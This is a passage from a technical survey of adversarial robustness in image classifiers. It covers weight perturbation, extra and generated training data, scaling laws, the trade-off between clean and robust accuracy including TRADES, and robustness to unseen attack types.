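*Adversarial weight perturbation* aims to reduce robust overfitting by attacking the network's weights as well as its inputs. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) found that when a network overfits, its loss on attacked pictures becomes more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Methods with a smaller gap between training and test robustness produced networks with a flatter loss around their weights.

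The method searches for such flat regions directly. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack the pictures in the batch with PGD as usual.
2. Keep the altered pictures fixed and change the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss of the whole batch.
3. Compute the gradient at these worse weights and take an ordinary step that lowers the loss.
4. Undo the change from step 2.

In the main experiments, step 2 changed each layer's weights by at most 0.5% of their size. A relative limit makes sense because multiplying one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

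Suppose one setting of the weights has a training loss of 0.3 that can rise to 1.2 when the weights change within this limit, and another has a loss of 0.4 that can rise only to 0.5. The first is better under ordinary adversarial training, but the second is better under weight perturbation, which minimises the loss after the worst-case change. A statistical bound on the error on new data supports choosing the second. The bound includes the average rise in the training loss when random noise changes the weights. The worst-case rise is at least as large as this average, so lowering the worst-case rise tightens the bound.

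On an 18-layer network trained with plain PGD training, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD peaked at 52.8% and fell to 44.4% by the end of training. With weight perturbation, it was 54.7% at the end, and training took about 8% longer. Weight perturbation also raised a wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. Random changes to the weights had almost no effect until they were large enough to make training harder.

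*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. Small weight changes also slightly improved the best robust accuracy reached during training, but large ones reduced it because the network used up capacity withstanding them. This fits another 2020 result, in which weight perturbation added only half a point under AutoAttack to a network already trained with extra unlabelled pictures. *S2O*, a newer method from Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), penalises correlations between weights, again based on a bound for new attacked data.

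### Pictures that do harm

Not every training picture helps. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often the network got them wrong during training. They then dropped 10,000 pictures late in training and measured accuracy with adaptive auto attack, a different test from AutoAttack:

| Pictures dropped | Clean | Robust |
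|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The network became more robust, though less accurate on clean pictures, after losing a fifth of its training data. Lee and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fit hard pictures only by memorising their labels. The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest pictures when they trained it on them, and 0% when they didn't. Part of that gap arises because they chose pictures that networks tend to get wrong.

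A second experiment is more convincing. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest pictures gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%, almost as good as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest pictures gave 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, and the robust figure is worse than guessing among ten classes. Adversarial training on the easiest pictures gave 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy. The hard pictures therefore contain useful information about the classes, but small changes can apparently destroy it.

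Dropping pictures wastes that information, and the best number to drop varies with the budget. The researchers instead made the labels of hard pictures less certain by moving part of the probability to the other classes, in proportion to each picture's difficulty. Easy pictures kept their full labels. Robust accuracy rose to 54.03% with almost no loss of clean accuracy (87.13%). On CIFAR-100, the same change raised robust accuracy from 27.36% to 29.33%.

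### Labels from an ordinary classifier

Collecting hundreds of thousands of extra pictures is easy, but labelling them is expensive. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* explains why labels may not be the bottleneck. A model fails on an attacked picture only if it misclassifies the clean version or if some allowed change alters its prediction. Therefore

robust error ≤ clean error + share of pictures with an unstable prediction

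Only the first term on the right needs labels, so we can measure and reduce the second on unlabelled images, as VAT does by penalising changes in predictions.

In the Gaussian model, one labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is almost always right on clean inputs. That classifier can label thousands of unlabelled examples with very few mistakes, and a classifier built from the average of all of them is robust. Unlabelled data can therefore supply almost all the extra data that robustness needs, provided that the first classifier is good.

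Robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies this to real pictures:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures.
2. Use its predictions as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, minimising the loss on labelled pictures plus λ times the loss on pseudo-labelled ones.

The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it is used only on clean pictures. Carmon's team used the TRADES loss in the third step. RobustBench lists their network at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. The original TRADES network, which is somewhat larger but had no extra pictures, scores lower on both, at 84.92% and 53.08%.

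In the same year, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues tried fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training, alongside their multi-step version of VAT. Their entry uses the same architecture as Carmon's and reaches 86.46% clean and 56.03% robust accuracy. The 3.5-point difference in robust accuracy doesn't show that either idea is better, because the two groups chose their losses and training settings separately.

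The extra 500,000 pictures came from the same collection of 80 million small web pictures as CIFAR-10's labelled ones, an advantage for both teams that other applications may lack. Unlabelled pictures from elsewhere may contain other classes, which caused trouble for semi-supervised learning even without attacks.

### Generated pictures

When no such collection exists, a generative model can supply the pictures. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. After training on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 pictures, it can produce any number of new ones.

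Generated images can help even though the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier could also use directly. A classifier trained on the same 50,000 pictures hundreds of times can memorise them, which it can't do with pictures used only once. The generator also produces plausible images that fall between the originals.

The RobustBench results below show the progress so far. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) reported the results in the first two rows, with and without extra real images. Gowal and colleagues (2021) then used 100 million generated images, and Wang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million from a better diffusion model. The models in the first four rows share the same 70-layer architecture, and the model in the last row has 94 layers.

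| Extra pictures | Clean | AutoAttack and other known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million generated, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

By 2021, generated images improved robustness as much as extra real images did. Two years later, training on half as many images from a better generator raised robust accuracy by another 4.6 points, although other training settings may have contributed. On a smaller 28-layer network, Wang's team reached 67.31% with 20 million generated images, compared with 63.38% for Gowal's team with 100 million.

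Bartoldson and colleagues tested the effect of picture quality more systematically. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's representations of generated and real pictures, and is zero when those statistics are identical. Changing the number of denoising steps let them vary quality with a single diffusion model, whose FID was 35.54 with 5 steps, 6.79 with 7 and 1.82 with 20.

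### A formula for robustness

They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures from seven generator settings. The networks saw almost every picture just once, altered by ten steps of PGD. The testers then attacked the real CIFAR-10 test pictures with 40 PGD steps. For a network with N weights, D training pictures and generator distance F, their fitted law for the test loss is

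L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss, which is computed on both clean and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. The third depends only on the quality of the images, so it remains however large the network and dataset become. A separate fit gives robust accuracy as approximately 1.26 − 0.75L.

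With the largest network, 100 million pictures and the best generator (F = 1.65), the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, and the predicted accuracy is 71%. Doubling the number of pictures would add about 1.2 points, and doubling the network about 0.7. Most of the remaining loss is in the third term, which neither change can reduce.

Picture quality therefore sets a ceiling that more pictures cannot raise. With unlimited pictures and an unlimited network, the formula puts that ceiling at about 76% for F = 6.79, 84% for F = 1.65 and 90% for perfect pictures.

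The researchers fitted the formula's constants on four of the generator settings, and it then accurately predicted the losses for two others. Its predictions were poor for the worst generator, which had an FID of 35.54, so they needed a more complicated version for that one. Two other forms of the law led to broadly similar conclusions.

The law also helps divide a fixed amount of computation between the network and the data. With good pictures, the size of the network and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, compared with the record holder's 70.69%. The record of 73.71% came from a network with 366 million weights, which processed 500 million generated pictures (300 million of them distinct),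 with one real picture mixed in for every seven. It was still first on RobustBench in April 2026.

A classifier trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, though the generators were trained on real photographs.

Scaling up further would soon become impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for the record network, and it would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

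The estimate is very uncertain because the predicted curve is almost flat near 90%. With the published constants, which are rounded, the curve levels off at 89.8%, slightly below the researchers' estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%. A small error in the ceiling could therefore reduce the estimate from 10^30 to far less, or mean that the curve never reaches human accuracy. It is more certain that this recipe yields less and less with each further increase in size.

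### When the attacked picture no longer fits its label

Part of the shortfall comes from invalid test pictures. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the altered versions. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one human got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

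In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the humans gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered horse looked like a dog. In the rest, the object had become too unclear to recognise. The researchers found signs that the weaker attacks used in training produce such pictures too.

The often-quoted figure of 10% is the average human error on all the attacked pictures, assuming that people would correctly classify the 7,371 that the network got right. The three participants were only about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions of the other 2,629 pictures, so they would have made roughly a third of their mistakes even without the attack. They also worked on the study, and the pictures came from attacks on a single network. The agreement between human accuracy and the scaling law's ceiling is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because both numbers are rough.

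Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so bad labels don't explain why networks lag behind people, though they do make 100% an unrealistic target on this benchmark.

### More data without adversarial training

Large commercial datasets contain billions of pictures, and it would be convenient if their size alone made models robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models that had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that an alteration makes the model misclassify. Across the models it followed

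success rate in % = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training pictures)

Ten times as much data lowers the success rate by about 3 points. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the line falls only from 36% to 23%. Even this may overstate the effect of data, because the models with more data also tended to be larger, and ten times as many weights went with a reduction of 13.4 points.

Careful selection of the pictures seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from a curated collection without labels and had a success rate of 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures from the web came close but did no better.

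These attacks also differed from the others in this section. They included coloured masks over the picture, added objects, blur and changes of artistic style. They had no size limit and did not use the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore do not show how much a larger dataset helps an ordinary model against small changes computed from its gradients.

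## What does robustness cost in ordinary accuracy?

A network trained on attacks usually classifies fewer unaltered pictures correctly than the same network after ordinary training. Papers on robust models seldom report the ordinarily trained network's accuracy, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost by training on attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the missing figures for 186 models from RobustBench, covering four combinations of dataset and budget.

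### The measured gap

Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with several reference points, including the best and the median ordinary model on a public leaderboard and the best ordinary model up to the year the robust model appeared. The most informative reference is an ordinary network with the same architecture, because the accuracy gaps in the other comparisons also include the advantage of better designs. Where nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture, Bunzel used the figure for a closely related one.

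These are the mean gaps in percentage points. The last column gives the number of exactly matched models in brackets.

| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
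| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |

The lowest and highest figures in the last column, 4.0 and 14.0 points, are based on only nine and ten models respectively. The baselines also come from sources that train their models differently, including the original architecture papers, a software library and two public code projects. For WideResNet-28-10, a popular architecture, Bunzel uses a CIFAR-10 baseline of 96.0%, while the ordinary network of that design on RobustBench scores 94.78%, so the choice of baseline alone changes the gap by 1.2 points.

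The averages also mix very different models. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra data, which hides part of the drop in clean accuracy that comes with robustness. Four others have a robust accuracy below 2%, so their high clean accuracy is no evidence of how large that drop is.

A comparison within one laboratory avoids most of these problems. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network with PGD at several budgets and tested each version at the budget it had trained with:

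| Budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The loss in clean accuracy grows from under 3 percentage points to almost 13. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, using clean images for half of each batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

Whether this loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. With adversarial training, the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images and gained 42.3 under attack. If all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained network is better than its ordinary counterpart only when more than about 16% of inputs are attacks. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 3% for the WideResNet-28-10 that Wang's team trained on 20 million generated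 images, which has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that no training method can avoid the cost for some kinds of data, even with unlimited examples. They prove this for a simple artificial distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
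- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent and normally distributed, with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature is right 95% of the time. Each of the others has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

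An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η or more is at most

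pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

We can get the same number by counting. In 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature points to the wrong class, while the weak features come from the true one. A classifier with 99% accuracy gets only 1% of all inputs wrong, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack, 95% of inputs show the same contradiction, but now the reliable feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish them from the clean contradictions, so it again follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time, and these inputs contribute at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% to its accuracy. In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, all the features point to the wrong class.

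The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches 95% accuracy, both clean and robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the worst-case loss makes a linear classifier use only that feature, while ordinary training gives more than 99% clean and less than 1% robust accuracy (for slightly larger η).

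### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The theorem matters for photographs only if they contain weak but useful patterns that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such patterns in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. If each picture has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the allowed change δ to each picture that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust.

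Their most surprising experiment trained a network on pictures whose labels all looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. For each picture, pick a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to another one.
3. Alter the picture slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered picture with the target class.
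5. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on the original, correctly labelled test pictures.

To a person, the new training set might show a dog with the label "cat". A network that learned from what people see should do no better than chance on the test set if the targets were random. With a fixed rule it should do worse than chance, because every dog in training had the same wrong label. These were the test accuracies, with Restricted ImageNet standing for a version of ImageNet that has only a few broad classes:

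| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards random classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify unaltered pictures. Some robust information could have leaked into the set with random targets, since the attack may slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. The set with targets chosen by a fixed rule is a better control, because its visible features point to the wrong class.

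In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. For every training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal features for both. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new pictures was substantially robust on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to build the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on how the network is trained.

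Non-robust features also help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns. But they don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed attacks from which a network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

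A model can give up non-robust patterns without losing accuracy if the robust features predict well enough to replace them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting in which ordinary training produces a non-robust classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on standard image collections. They measured the l-infinity distance from every CIFAR-10 training picture to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The results were similar on MNIST, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

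If any two classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to a budget of r. A picture of a cat is at distance zero from the class of cats and at least 2r from the class of dogs, so after a change of size r it is at most r from the cats and at least r from the dogs. This argument doesn't apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because its normally distributed features can take any value and so its classes overlap.

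The proof is sound, but the measured distances are weak evidence that photographs meet its condition. The l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single value, and two pictures with 3,072 values almost always differ a lot in at least one. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, even the closest pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attack needs a budget of only 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier for that distribution can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust.

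Human judgements are also evidence against a strict separation between classes. In tests by Bartoldson and colleagues, people sometimes agreed with the network's wrong answer on pictures altered by at most 8/255, which shouldn't happen if the classes, as people see them, are more than 16/255 apart.

Yang and colleagues' training results are better evidence. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training pictures and about 93% of attacked ones, so accuracy and robustness hardly conflicted on pictures it had seen. On test pictures, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Its clean accuracy was 16.3 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 6.2 points for an ordinary network. Much of the loss in ordinary accuracy therefore arises on new pictures.

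Dropout reduced this problem on SVHN. It raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, the most robust network with dropout reached only 84.7% clean accuracy, about nine points below ordinary training.

### How correct examples can make a model worse

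Adding correctly labelled examples can reduce accuracy, odd as that seems. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can happen in linear regression, even when the true rule is linear and the labels have no noise, so a perfect linear model exists.

Suppose the true output for three inputs is 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 1·x₃. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which is (0, 0, 1). Its first weight is off by 1 and the other two are right.

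Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose true output is 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the shortest vector that fits both examples is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second has risen from 0 to 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and their average squares are 1 and 9, the expected squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to

1 × 0.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 2.5

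The extra example was correct, but there was too little data to determine how to divide its effect between two weights, and the learner chose a poor weight for the input that varies most. If the examples cover every direction, the data determine the weights and the harm disappears.

Raghunathan and colleagues found a matching pattern on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between PGD training and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images. They also proved that robust self-training, which adds pseudo-labelled examples, removes the conflict in this kind of regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every labelled-set size they tried.

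Tsipras and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the amount of data. With few examples, especially on MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, and it fell behind ordinary training only with more examples. So the loss of accuracy need not shrink steadily as data grow, and we can't infer from either trend how large it would be with unlimited images.

The two sides are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data distributions, a model can't be both highly accurate and robust, and the relabelling experiments showed that networks use fragile patterns in real photographs. Neither result shows that this trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. The training results of Yang and colleagues and the shrinking gap on CIFAR-10 show that limited data and imperfect methods cause at least part of the current loss of accuracy, but not that all of it can be eliminated.

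### TRADES

Whatever causes the conflict, a developer may want to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed TRADES for this purpose. They begin by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. Because this second term counts only correctly classified pictures, the inequality from the previous section becomes an equation.

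On RobustBench, the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The TRADES network with the same architecture has a clean error of 15.1%, which is 2.2 points higher, and a boundary error of 31.8%, which is 11.3 points lower.

Neither error has a useful gradient, so each needs a smooth substitute. Suppose there are two labels, y = ±1, and the model predicts the sign of a score f(x). The model is wrong when f(x)·y is zero or negative. A decreasing surrogate loss φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 is at least 1 in that case, so the average of φ(f(x)·y) is an upper bound on the clean error. A picture contributes to the boundary error only if some allowed x′ makes f(x)·f(x′) zero or negative. For any positive λ, the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over allowed x′, averaged over pictures, is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error.

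For more than two labels, cross-entropy replaces the first term and a measure of the difference between two predictions replaces the second:

minimise over θ the average of [ ℓ(x, y; θ) + β · max over δ of D( p(x; θ), p(x + δ; θ) ) ]

Here β corresponds to 1/λ, p is the model's list of probabilities, and D is usually the KL divergence. The second term doesn't use the label and closely resembles the penalty in VAT, but TRADES searches for δ with about ten steps of PGD.

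The weight β determines which of two models has the lower total loss. Suppose one model has a clean loss of 0.1 and an average worst-case divergence of 0.5, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.2, the totals are 0.20 and 0.32, so training favors the first, more accurate model. With β = 1, they are 0.6 and 0.4, so training favors the second, more stable one.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues varied β for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

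| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Each added point of robust accuracy means a larger loss of clean accuracy at higher values. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2, while going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. Stronger attacks would lower the robust accuracy figures, as AutoAttack did for the wide TRADES network.

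TRADES lets the developer adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy, but it doesn't clearly offer a better trade-off than PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched its robustness with plain PGD training by stopping early. Larger networks and synthetic data have improved both clean and robust accuracy. One entry on RobustBench combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than the 94.78% of the ordinary network on the list, though the combination is much larger.

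### Attacks that raise clean accuracy

Attacks can be useful as extra training data even when clean accuracy is the only goal, as they were for VAT and in the small-data experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie and colleagues, 2019) made this work on the full ImageNet training set with a method called AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suspected that mixing clean and attacked pictures usually hurts accuracy because the two kinds produce different statistics inside the network. Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of each batch, and a mixed batch gives values that suit neither kind.

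AdvProp keeps two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean pictures and one for attacked ones, and trains all its other weights on both. After training, the developer discards the set for attacked pictures. For the large network EfficientNet-B7, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. AdvProp isn't meant as a defence, so this result shows that training on attacked pictures can improve ordinary accuracy, but not that a network can withstand strong attacks without losing ordinary accuracy.

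### Guarding against most changes instead of the worst

Another proposal is to require less robustness. A model's probabilistic robustness at a picture is the chance that it still gives the right answer after a random change drawn from a fixed distribution. If a model fails on one change in a million, its worst-case robustness at that picture is zero, but its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%. Robey and co-workers proposed training for probabilistic robustness in 2022. Some methods of this kind minimise the average loss over only the most harmful fraction of random changes.

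Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training method from a lower bound on this probability. The attack doesn't look for the single worst change. It draws altered pictures at random, with a probability density proportional to

exp( c₂ · loss − c₁ · squared distance from the original )

so that harmful pictures close to the original are the most likely. To draw one, the program starts from a random picture and alternates between adding noise and taking a gradient step. The classifier then trains on a weighted average of the losses in the batch, in which an altered picture with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to exp(−βℓ). This β is a new constant, unrelated to the one in TRADES, and it gives less weight to the most extreme attacks.

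These results are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two noise scales. This robustness can exceed clean accuracy, so it is evidently measured only on pictures that the model classifies correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
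| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Compared with PGD training, the method improves resistance to strong noise by 3.6 points here and by 12.9 points for the same network on CIFAR-100. But here it recovers only 0.4 of the 11.75 points of clean accuracy that PGD training lost, and its accuracy under PGD attack is 13.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is about a point lower than with PGD training.

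The random search for attacks is a more likely cause of the difference from PGD training than the weighting is. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir suggest a β of about 0.001, and at that value a picture with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0. A model trained this way could suit a camera that has to cope with accidental noise, but attackers who can search for the rare harmful change would fool it more easily than they would fool a PGD-trained model.

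## Does the protection extend to attacks not seen in training?

Testers usually attack a robust model with the norm and budget used in its training, but a real attacker can choose others. An attacker can make larger changes, spread them differently over the picture, or alter it in other ways, such as rotating it, recolouring it or covering part of it with a patch. The pictures may also come from a different source than the training data, and so look different before any attack.

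### Larger budgets and other norms

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the budget grows. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 706 robust models and found that those more robust to their training attack also tend to be more robust to larger budgets and other norms. A straight line accounts for over 70% of the variation between models in each case.

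The drop can still be large, because different norms allow different changes. On a CIFAR image, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an l2 length of up to √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, which exceeds an l2 budget of 1. But an attacker with that l2 budget can change 100 values by 0.1 each, which is over three times the l-infinity limit.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.0% at that budget, but only 19.2% with an l2 budget of 1. Accuracy was 4.8% under StAdv, which distorts an image by shifting its pixels slightly, and 54.5% under a recolouring attack.

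### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that training on several kinds of attack, an obvious remedy, can't work for some data. They used a data distribution from Tsipras and colleagues, in which an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse 10,000 weak features but not the one reliable feature.

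An l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and here it has the opposite effect. A budget of 2 is enough to turn the reliable feature from +1 to −1, while reversing the weak features would take 600.

Any classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label. If the l1 attacker reverses the reliable feature of every input labelled +1, and the l-infinity attacker raises every weak feature by 0.06 for inputs labelled −1, then both groups have exactly the same distribution. A classifier that gets 80% of one group right therefore gets 80% of the other wrong. The same argument works with the labels swapped.

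A second theorem gives almost the same result for l-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts, which can move the reliable feature elsewhere in the picture. A classifier that ignores everywhere the feature might be has only the weak features left, and the l-infinity attacker can reverse those. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are far more complex, so neither theorem shows that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

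### Training on several attacks at once

Their training method computes one attack of each type for every picture. It then follows one of two rules:

- The average rule minimises the mean of the losses, which targets the average error across attack types.
- The maximum rule minimises only the highest loss, which targets an attacker who picks the worst type for each picture.

If a pixel attack gives a loss of 0.5 and a rotation gives 2.0, the average rule gives a training loss of 1.25 and the maximum rule gives 2.0. Under both rules, the time spent on attacks grows with the number of attack types.

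Tramèr and Boneh tested the rules on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, an l1 budget of 7.84, and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. Union accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack type in the test:

| Training | Union of l-infinity and l1 | Union of l-infinity and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
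| L1 only | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation only | – | 0.0% |
| Both, average rule | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, maximum rule | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit set by specialised networks | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Two networks each specialise in one attack, and the last row gives the lower of their accuracies on those attacks. A single network that matched both specialists could do no better. Training on both attacks comes within about five points of this limit, so the conflict is far milder than in the theorems. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, which suggests that the shortfall arises mostly on new ones.

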